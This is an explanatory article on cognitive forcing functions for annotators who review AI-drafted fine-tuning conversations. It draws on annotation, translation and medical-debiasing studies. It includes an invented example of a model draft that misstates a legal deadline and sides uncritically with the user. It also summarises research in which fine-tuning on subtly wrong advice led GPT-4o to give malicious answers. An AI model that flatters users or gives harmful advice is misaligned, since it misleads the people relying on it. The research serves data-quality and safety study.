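# Cognitive forcing functions for annotators who review AI-drafted training conversations

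## How model drafts become training data, and what a cognitive forcing function is

A cognitive forcing function is a step built into a task at the moment of decision that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person reason about the case. The usual examples from medicine are checklists and pauses before a diagnosis, and researchers have recently tried similar steps with people who take advice from AI systems. These steps might also help annotators, whom AI developers pay to write, edit, label or approve the data that trains or tests a model. Annotators often start from a conversation or reply that a model has drafted, which they have to accept, edit or reject. Many drafts are good, so a quick acceptance is often right, but when an annotator accepts a flawed draft, its mistakes go into the next model's training data.

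### One draft on its way to the training set

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Here each example is a conversation: the turns so far, and the reply that the model should learn to give. The training procedure goes through the reply token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and adjusts the model so that each token becomes more probable, given everything before it. For a conversation x and a reply with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it lowers the quantity

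loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Truth does not appear anywhere in that sum. A wrong number in an approved reply gets the same push as a right one.

In an invented example, a user writes that a landlord has kept the whole deposit, insists that the flat was spotless, and asks whether this is allowed. A model drafts a polite, well-organised reply of about 300 words with three faults. It cites a statute but gives the deadline for returning the deposit as 60 days, when the statute allows 30. It treats the user's account as fact and calls the landlord's conduct illegal without mentioning possible damage or unpaid rent. It also includes no question about where the flat is, although deposit rules vary by location and the cited statute may not apply there.

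The draft appears on an annotator's screen below the user's message. The annotator can accept it unchanged, edit it, or reject it. A rejected draft is discarded, or somebody writes a replacement. A second person or a program then checks quality, and whatever passes is added to the training set.

Companies arrange these stages differently. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's version in unusual detail, though IBM uses the conversations to test models, not to train them. An annotator types a question, a model finds source passages and answers from them, and the annotator edits the answer until it is complete and faithful to the passages. Before the annotator can export the finished conversation, the software shows a checklist of the properties it should have. A second annotator then reads the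 conversation, corrects what can still be corrected, and accepts or rejects it. This review cut one batch from an outside annotation firm from 251 conversations to 173. It removed fewer of the conversations from IBM's own annotators, who could ask the researchers questions directly, cutting 127 to 110.

In *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025), three to five annotators comment on a model's reply, and different annotators edit the reply to address the comments. Replies that most commenters found perfect or completely unhelpful are not edited. The edited replies teach a model to edit, but the human work is much the same. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a chatbot project, annotators rate and rank replies and rewrite the poor ones under set guidelines. For *Echo-N1* (2025), a project on AI companions, models simulated both sides of a conversation, and human curators then repaired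 logical inconsistencies and awkward flow. The landlord draft would be a hard case for curators with that brief, because a false deadline can be perfectly coherent.

Annotators also tend to get the material that can't be checked automatically. A software test can't detect, for example, that a reply takes a tenant's side too readily. In the data for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, about 600,000 samples were reasoning problems, largely mathematics and code, and the developers kept only answers that a rule or a comparison with a reference answer had marked correct. The other 200,000 or so include writing, factual questions and translation, and the developers say that people checked these for accuracy. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides the data the same way. An earlier model writes the creative, role-play and simple question-answering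 replies, and annotators verify them.

### Why developers start from drafts

The most obvious reason to start from model drafts is speed. In *Fine-tuning with HED-IT* (Occhipinti, Marchi and colleagues, 2024), one annotator wrote 17 dialogues an hour from scratch and edited 39 machine-written ones an hour. The figures come from one person working on everyday Italian conversation, so the exact ratio may not hold elsewhere, but it is not surprising that editing was faster.

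Cost and scale also favor model drafts. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes model-written coding dialogues as cheaper than intensive human annotation, available in larger numbers, and not limited by annotators' expertise. Models produced most of Meta's fine-tuning data. The fine-tuning examples averaged 4.7 turns and about 850 tokens, and few people would want to write thousands of conversations that long from scratch.

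At thirty-nine dialogues an hour, an annotator has about 92 seconds for each, which is enough to smooth a clumsy sentence and remove a repetition but not to find and read a statute. Casual dialogue seldom needs that kind of checking, but the landlord draft does. If a project allows only as much time for legal or medical drafts as for casual ones, annotators effectively won't be able to look anything up.

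Better drafts may make this worse. For conversations in which the model uses software tools, Meta first fine-tuned it on synthetic examples so that annotators would have fewer edits to make. This is sensible, but it also makes the remaining faults rarer and leaves them in cleaner text, where annotators have less reason to look for them.

### What a missed error costs

If an annotator overlooks the 60-day deadline, the error stays in a training example that influences how a model answers everyone who asks about deposits. That model may then write the next round of drafts. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, describe this as a recursive cycle, in which errors that people accept today become embedded in the next generation of models and shape later human decisions.

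Some evidence suggests that the damage can spread beyond the subject of the error. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately wrong advice in one field at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance. The resulting models gave malicious or unethical replies to unrelated questions. When asked for a way to make money quickly, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice, which matters for annotation because subtle errors are presumably the ones reviewers miss. When the training set mixed good and bad examples, a mild effect appeared with 25% subtly wrong health answers, while insecure computer code had to make up 75% of the set.

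These experiments differ from ordinary annotation. The wrong answers were deliberate and concentrated in one field, and a project that accepted one seriously wrong conversation in four would have problems beyond this effect. The effect was also easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code almost removed it from a model that had learned from insecure code. So the more likely harm from careless acceptance is a model that repeats false deadlines and agrees with whoever is talking. Still, the OpenAI team advises developers to prioritize verifying data used near the end of training, which is usually when fine-tuning conversations are added.

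### Two ways to be wrong

Overreliance means following an AI's suggestion when it is wrong. Medical and aviation research often calls it automation bias. To measure it in annotators one needs two numbers, because a reviewer can fail in two directions. Beck and colleagues write of annotators who undercorrect, by overlooking mistakes, and who overcorrect, by changing suggestions that were right. As fractions:

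undercorrection = faulty drafts left as they are ÷ all faulty drafts

overcorrection = sound drafts changed or rejected ÷ all sound drafts

Suppose four of ten drafts are faulty. A hurried annotator fixes one of the four, approves the other three, and needlessly rewrites one of the six good drafts. The table compares this annotator with two who do not read the drafts at all.

| Annotator | Undercorrection | Overcorrection | Right decisions |
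|---|---|---|---|
| Reads in a hurry | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 6 (17%) | 6 of 10 |
| Accepts everything | 4 of 4 (100%) | 0 of 6 (0%) | 6 of 10 |
| Rejects everything | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 6 (100%) | 4 of 10 |

The hurried annotator and the one who accepts everything have the same overall accuracy, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them. The last row shows the risk of a remedy that merely makes annotators suspicious. It will reduce undercorrection, but only by making them throw away good drafts too.

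Either fraction is meaningful only if someone knows which drafts are faulty. One way to know is for the researcher to plant errors, which means putting faults into drafts on purpose to see whether reviewers notice them. In a long draft, an annotator can change one thing and miss the fault. If an annotator adds a question about jurisdiction to the landlord reply but leaves the false 60-day deadline alone, the draft isn't counted as undercorrected because it was changed, yet the deadline still reaches the training set. For conversations, it is probably better to count each fault separately.

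### Fast habit, slow reasoning

Psychologists often divide thinking into two processes, usually called System 1 and System 2. System 1 quickly recognises a pattern and acts on it with little effort. System 2 weighs the features of a case deliberately, and people rarely start it because it is tiring. Experienced clinicians seem to rely on System 1 more than novices do, according to the research reviewed in *Cardiac examination and the effect of dual-processing instruction in a cardiopulmonary simulator*, and it serves them well until a case only resembles a familiar one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) apply this account to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They argue that people rarely weigh each suggestion and instead follow their general view of how competent the AI is. An annotator who has already read forty decent drafts that day has such a view, and the landlord draft looks like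 those forty.

A cognitive forcing function interrupts the fast process and triggers the slow one at the time of the decision. Buçinca and colleagues include fairly mild steps, such as a wait before the AI's suggestion appears or a button that the person must press to see it. They also include designs, best called commit-first, in which the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the suggestion. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, define the term more strictly, as a design that requires some specific reasoning or verification before the person can go on. The difference matters in practice because an annotator can spend a thirty-second wait looking at a phone instead of thinking about the draft.

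Slow reasoning does not prevent every error. Anchoring, the pull of a first suggestion on later judgement, can affect even a person who is thinking carefully. An annotator who has read "60 days" in the draft may check that figure and still judge the rest of the reply using the draft as a starting point. This is the main argument for asking annotators for a judgement before they see the draft.

Developers can also use training to make annotators careful. Weeks before the landlord draft arrives, a course might teach the annotator tenancy law or the habit of doubting fluent text. Medical writers sometimes call such a habit a cognitive forcing strategy, which is easily confused with a forcing function. The clinician has to remember to use the strategy, whereas a forcing function is part of the task. Results from teaching such strategies are mixed. In trials covered by *Review of the Basics of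 Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, mental health professionals trained in cognitive errors made fewer diagnostic mistakes on written cases, but similar training did not reduce medical students' errors on computer-based cases.

A warning, such as a banner stating that AI output may contain errors, appears at the right moment, but the annotator can click past it and probably will after the first day. An explanation, perhaps a paragraph on why the model gave a deadline of 60 days, helps annotators who examine it. But Buçinca and colleagues point to evidence that many people don't examine explanations and take their mere presence as a sign of competence, which can increase overreliance. A forcing step for the same draft might keep the accept button locked until the annotator has entered the deadline and where it appears in the statute.

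IBM's export checklist comes close to being a forcing function, since annotators must go through it before they can finish the task. It is unclear whether it made them think, because Rosenthal and colleagues introduced it together with new instructions, worked examples and on-screen hints, and the improvement that followed cannot be credited to any one of them.

### From single decisions to whole conversations

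Most forcing steps were developed for single decisions, such as a diagnosis, a prediction, or, in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which ingredient to swap in a meal. Ghosh and colleagues observe that longer and more open-ended AI output changes the reviewer's job from verifying an outcome to judging whether the AI took a suitable approach. An annotator reviewing the landlord draft has to do both. The deadline is a single fact, and a locked button could make the annotator look it up. To catch the one-sidedness, the annotator has to imagine what the landlord would say. The draft also fails to ask about jurisdiction, and that omission leaves nothing on the screen to check.

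It is unclear whether forcing steps built for single decisions can work on this task, where one draft may have several different faults or none, and the next draft is already waiting. No published experiment appears to test them directly on annotators editing fine-tuning conversations, so an answer has to be inferred from related work. The closest studies are of annotators who review a model's suggested labels.

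## What annotators do when they are shown a model's suggestion

Most controlled experiments on how annotators treat a model's suggestions concern labels. The annotator sees a passage or table and the category or number the model proposes, then keeps or changes the suggestion. Because the suggestion is so short, researchers can count exactly how often people accept it. Fine-tuning drafts are prose, and there is less evidence on how people treat suggested prose. Most of it is records of how much people edited, plus a few studies that counted the errors translators left in machine output.

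### Labels drift towards the model

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers make more than 7,000 annotations of quotes from recorded community conversations. The main set was 200 quotes from New York conversations about Covid-19 and vaccine decisions. A second set, from conversations held before Boston's 2021 mayoral election, served as a partial check. For New York, annotators read quotes of about a hundred words and picked whichever labels applied from a list of 20, such as "Family & Friends" or "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each quote, and a label normally counted if at least three of them chose it. The task leaves a lot to interpretation, and in a trial run annotators working alone reached only low to medium agreement.

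One group saw no suggestions. The others saw labels from OpenAI's GPT-4 in one of three ways: in a list headed "Suggested tags" under the quote, in the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", or already highlighted. The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also chose, by how many of the five had to agree.

| Votes needed | No suggestions | GPT-4's labels shown |
|---|---|---|
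| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Unanimous agreement was highest, at 38%, with the form that highlighted labels. Annotators found the labels about equally helpful whether or not they were told that an AI had suggested them. Suggestions from a second model, Llama 3.1, influenced annotators somewhat less, with 65% of its labels passing a three-vote majority.

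The shift also changed how good the model appeared to be. Researchers often score a model's labels against a human reference set with a measure called F1. It combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are in the reference set, with recall, the share of the reference labels that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The same GPT-4 answers averaged 0.47 against labels from people who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against labels from those who had reviewed GPT-4's suggestions. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. A team that asks annotators to review a model's labels, and then tests the model against the result, will probably overrate the model.

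The experiment can't show that all of this is overreliance, because there was no independent record of the right labels. A person choosing from 20 labels will overlook some that apply, and a suggestion can be a useful reminder. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), an annotation project that reveals the model's labels only after annotators have chosen their own, reports cases where the model found examples that people had missed.

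Still, reminders probably don't explain the whole change. Annotators applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotes without suggestions and to 19 with GPT-4's list, which would have changed an analyst's view of why these New Yorkers got vaccinated. The two models also matched each other (F1 of 0.62) better than either matched unassisted people. So the models seem to apply some labels by a different standard than unassisted people do, and annotators who saw the suggestions seem to have adopted it.

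Annotators who saw suggestions worked no faster than those who did not. The average time per quote was 54 seconds with no suggestions, 66 with highlighted labels and 78 with GPT-4's list. The suggestions may not have caused all of the extra time, because only the assisted groups also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were. The annotator of the Italian dialogues edited them more than twice as fast as writing them, but that was a different kind of task. A draft saves a lot of typing, whereas a suggested label saves only a click or two and adds something to read.

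Assisted annotators reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, but they did no better on test questions mixed in with the quotes. About 12% of answers to these questions were wrong across all groups. An annotator's confidence is therefore weak evidence of careful checking.

### Checking a figure against a table

Beck and colleagues used a labelling task with known answers, which makes it possible to tell whether participants were right to accept a suggestion. They showed 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the participant had to say whether the figure was right. (Scopes are the standard categories of emissions: a company's own, those from the energy it buys, and others along its supply chain.) The researchers,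 not an AI, wrote the suggestions, and they modelled the errors on ones that language models had made on similar tables. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

The experiment varied three things independently, the first of which was how much work it took to flag an error. Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they flagged an error, and the other half only had to flag it. Having to type a correction led people to flag fewer figures, so they accepted more wrong ones and rejected fewer right ones.

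The effect of requiring people to supply a value is less clear for accuracy. In the 2025 preprint's simple comparison, accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement, at 68% against 66%. It did not change in the preprint's regression, which adjusts for attitudes to AI, demographics and time spent. In the abstract of the journal version, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, Beck and colleagues again report that people made fewer corrections and accepted more errors under the requirement, but they report no gain or loss in accuracy from it.

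Annotators can miss more errors while their overall accuracy stays the same, because they can also reject fewer correct figures. But missed errors do more harm to a training set. The model learns the errors that annotators miss, whereas a needless correction often only takes up the annotator's time. A project that tracked only accuracy could add this requirement, see no change, and end up with worse data. Editing a draft imposes the same requirement, since an annotator can accept the landlord draft's 60-day deadline with a click, but one who doubts it has to find the right deadline.

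In the second variation, half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The offer made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small or too unlikely to matter, or participants may already have been doing their best. Larger or more certain rewards might still help, but the result suggests that carelessness was not the main problem.

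The third variation tested first impressions by making the first three suggestions all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. The two groups treated the remaining seven tables almost identically, which is surprising if people follow a general view of how competent the AI is. Perhaps they judged each table separately, or perhaps they arrived with a firm opinion of AI that three examples could not change.

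Results on attitudes give some support to the idea of a firm prior opinion. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors. The sceptics rejected more correct figures but caught enough extra errors to be more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues describe attitude as the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographics. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who favoured AI, and they are probably closest to an ordinary crowd of annotators.

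These results don't show that projects should simply hire sceptics. Attitudes were not assigned at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results. The mix of tables also favoured people who distrusted the suggestions. Four in seven figures were wrong, so a person who rejected every suggestion without looking would have scored 57%, not far below the actual average of about 67%. If nine drafts in ten were sound, the sceptics' extra rejections would reduce their accuracy much more, and their advantage could disappear.

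### Which errors people catch

The kind of error made a larger difference than any of the three variations. Participants caught 82% of digit slips, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or scope in the table. They caught only 31% of the errors they had to apply the task's definitions to spot, although those definitions were at the bottom of every screen. One suggestion was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two accepted ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Each of these rates is based on very few tables, so their order is more reliable than the exact numbers.

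Participants spent about as long on tables with wrong figures (54 seconds) as on tables with right ones (55 seconds), so wrong figures did not slow them down on average. A forcing step that relies on the annotator to notice something odd and then think harder would probably have helped little here.

The 60-day deadline in the landlord draft is just a wrong number, but it may be harder to catch than the easy errors in Beck's study. Beck's participants had the table in front of them, whereas an annotator reading the draft has no statute on the screen unless someone puts it there. The draft's one-sidedness is closer to the rule-based errors, because each sentence reads well and the annotator can see the fault only by applying a guideline about disputed facts.

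The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so some of these misses may be misreadings that would have happened anyway. It was also short, and ten tables are too few to show what happens to checking after several hours. *Improving annotation quality* (Beck, 2025) summarises a separate study in which annotators became slightly less likely to label statements hateful or offensive as the task went on.

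### Errors with a pattern

Long before chatbots, researchers studied suggested labels as "pre-annotation", in which software labels the material first and people correct it. Beck and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot on tagging words with their parts of speech. Errors that came through pre-annotation were more systematic, while those of people working alone were more random.

An annotator working alone may tag a difficult word wrongly in one sentence and correctly in the next. If software suggests the same wrong tag every time and annotators miss, say, a third of the cases, the remaining errors are all the same. Random errors partly cancel out when a model trains on many examples, but the model can learn a consistent error as a rule. Having several annotators vote also gives less protection when they have all seen the same wrong suggestion.

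This casts doubt on some of the earlier favourable findings about pre-annotation. Beck and colleagues note that studies by Lingren and colleagues in 2012 and 2014, which reported high quality for pre-annotated clinical text, often measured quality by agreement between annotators. Agreement can rise simply because everyone follows the software, as it probably did among Schroeder's annotators. The evidence that pre-annotation saves time may be stronger. Beck and colleagues cite 2023 work by Mikulová and colleagues in which it reduced time and cost, so Schroeder's finding on speed doesn't hold for every labelling task.

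### How much people edit model-written text

An annotator reviewing text can do more than keep or change a single answer, and the share of drafts that people change varies widely between projects. *WANLI* (2022) is a training set for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Two crowdworkers reviewed each of 118,724 machine-written examples and could revise the wording before choosing a label. Only 3.54% of the examples in the final set were revised. The share that workers tried to revise was higher, because the project kept a revision only if both workers had made one, and it dropped about 9% of the examples.

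*TalkFa* (2026), a collection of Farsi dialogues that GPT-4o produced and native speakers reviewed, is closer to fine-tuning data. In one part of the collection, the reviewers revised 19.1% of the dialogues in a first pass and 1.4% in a second, and the developers take the drop as a sign that quality had stabilized. That is possible, but the rate would also drop if the reviewers had fixed every fault they could notice and left the ones they couldn't. Without planted errors, the two explanations can't be distinguished.

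At the other extreme, experts rewrote between 80% and 100% of the model-drafted answers to open-ended questions in *DisastQA* (2026), a test of knowledge about disaster management. The project's policy was to have people rewrite and verify all of them. *Beemo* (2024), a collection of edited model replies, asked its 25 expert editors to check facts where necessary and change roughly 20% to 40% of each reply. Edit rates like these mostly reflect instructions. A manager can raise the rate by asking for more edits, and annotators can comply by rephrasing sentences that were fine.

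In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) hired 18 trained creative writers to edit 1,057 model-written paragraphs, mostly fiction, of about 200 words each. Of the 8,035 edits, 74% replaced wording, 18% deleted text and 8% added text. By a rough measure of similarity, 70% of the replacements and additions kept the original meaning. The most common reasons for editing were awkward wording (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), redundant explanation (18%) and cliché (17%).

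The study doesn't show that these writers ignore facts, because fiction gives them few to check and none of its seven categories covered false statements. But most edits in *TalkFa* also improved fluency, phrasing or cultural fit. Style faults are easy to see and quick to fix, so annotators probably notice them first. An annotator could make eight such edits to the landlord draft, feel that the review had been thorough, and still approve the 60 days. Omissions, such as the missing question about where the flat is, may get even less attention in an editing tool like Chakrabarty's, where writers selected a passage and rewrote it.

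The writers also made fewer edits to paragraphs they rated more highly, with about ten edits to those they rated 2 out of 10 and between two and three to those they rated 10. This is the right approach when editing for style, but annotators may also read polished replies less closely, and a very polished reply can contain a false deadline. The amount of editing also depended on the writer's habits. When three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one averaged 9.4 edits and the other two about six.

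Clinicians respond differently to AI-drafted replies to their patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025. In real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts, and nearly all of those they used needed edits. Time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Much of this caution may be because clinicians know the patient and are responsible for the reply. Annotators usually have neither that knowledge nor that responsibility, so low uptake among clinicians is no reason to expect annotators to use few suggestions.

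### What editors leave uncorrected

Missed errors in prose are harder to count than edits, because someone has to find all the errors first. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021) provided early evidence by having trained crowdworkers mark errors in short machine-written continuations of news articles. In pilot studies, any one worker had only a low to moderate chance of noticing a given error, but the errors they marked were usually real. These workers were looking for errors and had no draft they might be tempted to approve so they could move on. The models of the time also wrote much worse than current ones.

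Machine translation offers a closer parallel, because post-editors correct a fluent machine draft for publication. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared two groups who corrected French translations of English research abstracts about language technology. One group had 16 experts in that field, whom the researchers encouraged to edit translations of their own papers. The other had four people with a background in translation or linguistics. The researchers classified by hand every error and change in 24 abstracts that both groups had edited.

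| Outcome | Field experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Error corrected | 255 | 194 |
| Error changed but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Error left as it was | 68 | 131 |
| Sound text made worse | 33 | 26 |
| Sound text replaced by another sound version | 99 | 49 |

The experts left 68 of 353 errors (19%) untouched, even though they were editing translations of their own work with the original beside them. The translators left 131 of 358 (37%), but there were only four of them, so the gap between the groups could easily be due to individual differences. Including errors that were changed but not fixed, 28% remained after the experts' edits and 46% after the translators'. A project that counted every edited passage as corrected would miss the errors that were changed but not fixed.

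Both groups still improved the translations a great deal, but distortions of meaning and wrong technical terms were among the five most frequent errors left in each group's finished texts. The translators may have lacked the specialist knowledge to recognise some errors, or may have followed their profession's usual advice to make only necessary changes. An annotator without legal training who reviews the landlord draft is in a similar position and has no original to compare it with. Such an annotator would probably miss at least as many errors of substance, though no one has measured this.

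In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 of the study's 42 professional translators did the main editing task, correcting translations from English into Italian or Dutch. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors in the text, for example by negating a statement or changing a number. Some translators worked on plain text, while others saw highlights on words that might be wrong. Those with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of the planted errors, so some translators working on plain text were missing errors they could have fixed.

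Highlights had uneven effects on everything else. Translators into Italian edited more than twice as much with highlights as without, while translators into Dutch edited about a third less. Whether a passage got edited at all depended heavily on the translator. Each language had only three translators per condition, so the comparison between languages is shaky, but it suggests that the same interface can make one group of editors edit more and another edit more selectively.

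Most of the translators said afterwards that the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. The results on the planted errors suggest that they were at least partly wrong. Annotators may misjudge a forcing step in the same way, so counting the errors they catch is a better test of the step than asking them whether it helps.

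## Forcing functions in medical diagnosis

Much of the medical work on cognitive forcing goes back to Pat Croskerry, a professor at Dalhousie University in Canada. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), Croskerry argued that flawed thinking underlies most diagnostic errors in emergency departments and that doctors could prevent many of these errors. For example, a doctor who finds one broken bone on a hand X-ray may stop looking and miss a second. Croskerry wanted doctors to learn to monitor their own thinking and to deliberately apply a rule in situations that often mislead people. One such rule is to look for a second fracture after finding the first.

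Ten years later, *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) collected the steps that doctors and psychologists had proposed. They include checklists and planned time-outs, in which a surgical team pauses before going on. Several other steps make the doctor rule something out. Under a standing rule, for instance, a doctor can't make a diagnosis until they have excluded others that would be dangerous to miss. To "consider the opposite", the doctor looks for evidence against the first impression. Much of the list was untested clinical custom. Croskerry and colleagues could cite psychological experiments in favour of considering the opposite, but they had no published examples for standing rules or for ruling out the worst case.

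Ruling out alternatives should plausibly help because, as *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (2021) explains, the diagnoses that doctors have in mind determine what information they gather and how they interpret it. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* gives the example of a patient with diabetes and a red, warm, painful leg. This looks like a skin infection, and a doctor who thinks only of infection may never ask about recent surgery, which would point to a blood clot.

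The steps also differ in how strongly they constrain people. At one extreme, a hospital can remove concentrated potassium from its wards so that nobody can give it by mistake. At the other, the step depends on a doctor remembering a saying from medical school. Croskerry and colleagues call the whole range forcing functions, which makes the medical literature confusing. A trial of "cognitive forcing" may have tested a seminar that students attended weeks earlier, or a box that doctors had to fill in before they could continue.

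The best-known successes are checklists. Croskerry and colleagues cite one that reduced bloodstream infections from catheters and another that reduced deaths and complications after surgery. The catheter checklist reminded staff to carry out five procedures, and someone who has forgotten a procedure can do it when reminded. But a doctor who has settled on the wrong diagnosis can tick a box marked "considered alternatives" and keep the diagnosis.

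### A seminar three weeks earlier

Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, tested taught cognitive forcing strategies on 191 final-year medical students in Canada. During a four-week emergency medicine placement, 145 of them attended a 90-minute seminar on two biases: the tendency to stop searching after a first finding, and availability bias, the tendency to choose a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind. They practised countering both biases on example cases and received feedback. The other 46 students had the time for private study.

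More than three weeks later, all the students took a computer-based exam that included six test cases, each with an X-ray or an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). Two cases had a second diagnosis that a student might miss, and two had an uncommon diagnosis that looked like a common one. The other two had only one diagnosis, to see whether the training made students search too much.

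| Outcome | Seminar | No seminar |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Named a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Found the uncommon diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The middle row, which shows the medical equivalent of overcorrection, is the most informative. Students in both groups were at least as likely to report a second problem when none existed as to look for one that did. They were willing to search but apparently could not tell from the X-ray or electrocardiogram whether there was anything to find.

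The trial was not randomized. Sherbino and colleagues gave the seminar to the first eight groups of students to come through the placement and used the next three for comparison. With only 46 students in the comparison group, the trial could reliably detect only a large benefit, of about 20 percentage points. One seminar may also be too little to change a habit. Still, an onboarding course meant to make annotators careful would be much like that seminar, and this trial gives little reason to expect it to work.

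Sherbino and colleagues also suggest that beginners may have no habit of quick judgment to interrupt. Students often work through a case slowly and consciously because they haven't seen enough patients to recognise patterns, so advice to think harder adds little. If so, experienced doctors would benefit more, but the trial didn't include any.

### Steps on the screen

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a checklist built into the task. They wrote ten short cases, each designed to trigger a particular bias, and recruited doctors and medical students online. Participants were randomly assigned to solve the cases with or without the checklist, called SLOW. The name was a reminder to slow down, and its letters stood for prompts about how sure the participant was, what might be missing, whether the opposite could be true, and what the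 worst case would be. Those given the checklist had to complete it after each case before they could go on.

The tool did not help. Participants who used it got an average of 2.8 cases right out of ten, against 3.1 for those who did not (95% confidence interval for the difference: −0.94 to 0.45). Those with the tool took about 25 minutes in total, compared with 23 without it, or roughly 11 extra seconds per case, a difference that could easily be chance. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether participants clicked through the prompts, which seems likely, since four prompts are hard to consider seriously in 11 seconds.

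The researchers wanted about 168 participants but could analyze only 76, because most of the 300 people who signed up quit after a question or two or gave unusable answers. With so few participants, the trial can't rule out a small benefit. It does show that a step can be compulsory without making people think, at least among anonymous volunteers with nothing at stake. Annotators are paid, but they also have a queue of drafts waiting and would see the same prompts hundreds of times.

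O'Sullivan and Schofield also interviewed 20 doctors and students in Edinburgh, who talked through the same cases aloud, most of them using SLOW. Those who used the tool liked it and changed their minds slightly more often, and some made safer plans for the patient even when their diagnosis was still wrong. The interview itself may explain part of this, because people think more slowly when they have to explain their thinking aloud, and it is harder to skip a prompt with a researcher in the room. The researchers would probably have recommended the tool if they had run only the interviews.

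Other trials have been more favourable. Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, combined 29 controlled experiments with 2,732 medical students and professionals. All of the experiments tested tools for use during diagnosis, not courses beforehand. Because the experiments scored accuracy in different ways, the team converted each result to a common scale:

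g = (average score with the tool − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Without three experiments in which participants had practised with the tool first, the combined effect was g = 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a tool does better than about 58% of people without one, where 50% would mean no effect. In the SLOW trial, an effect of this size would have been about 0.3 of a case, too small to detect with 76 participants, so the trial's null result is compatible with the positive average.

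A gain this small may still be worth having if the step takes little time and effort. But Staal and colleagues could not identify any feature that made some tools work better than others, so their average does little to help a designer choose one. An earlier review of experiments, *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly, 2016), found consistent benefits from cognitive forcing and from guided reflection, in which the doctor goes back over the case and weighs the evidence for each possible diagnosis. "Consistent" seems too strong, because Sherbino's null result had appeared two years before the review, and some of the same reviewers later published an experiment titled *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (2018).

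Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases and simulations. Khan, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, say the same of research on doctors' thinking in general, and add that clinicians have little time, support or incentive to adopt new diagnostic practices. Clinicians on a busy ward could easily skip a step that helps slightly in a quiet experiment.

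### Hasty thinking or missing knowledge?

The mixed results have contributed to a long dispute about why doctors make diagnostic errors. Croskerry's approach is based on the idea that doctors usually have the knowledge they need but fail to use it because they decide too quickly. If so, pausing should often be enough to prevent the error. Others argue that many doctors who get a case wrong lack the necessary knowledge, which reflection can't supply.

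Croskerry's side still has many supporters. In *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a lecture for new emergency doctors, Ginsburg (2025) teaches that medical errors come largely from faulty thinking rather than lack of knowledge, and describes the evidence on bias training as mixed but leaning positive. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* (2026) takes the same position and cites an experiment by Chew and colleagues in which final-year students who had learned about biases did better than a comparison group on five cases with built-in biases.

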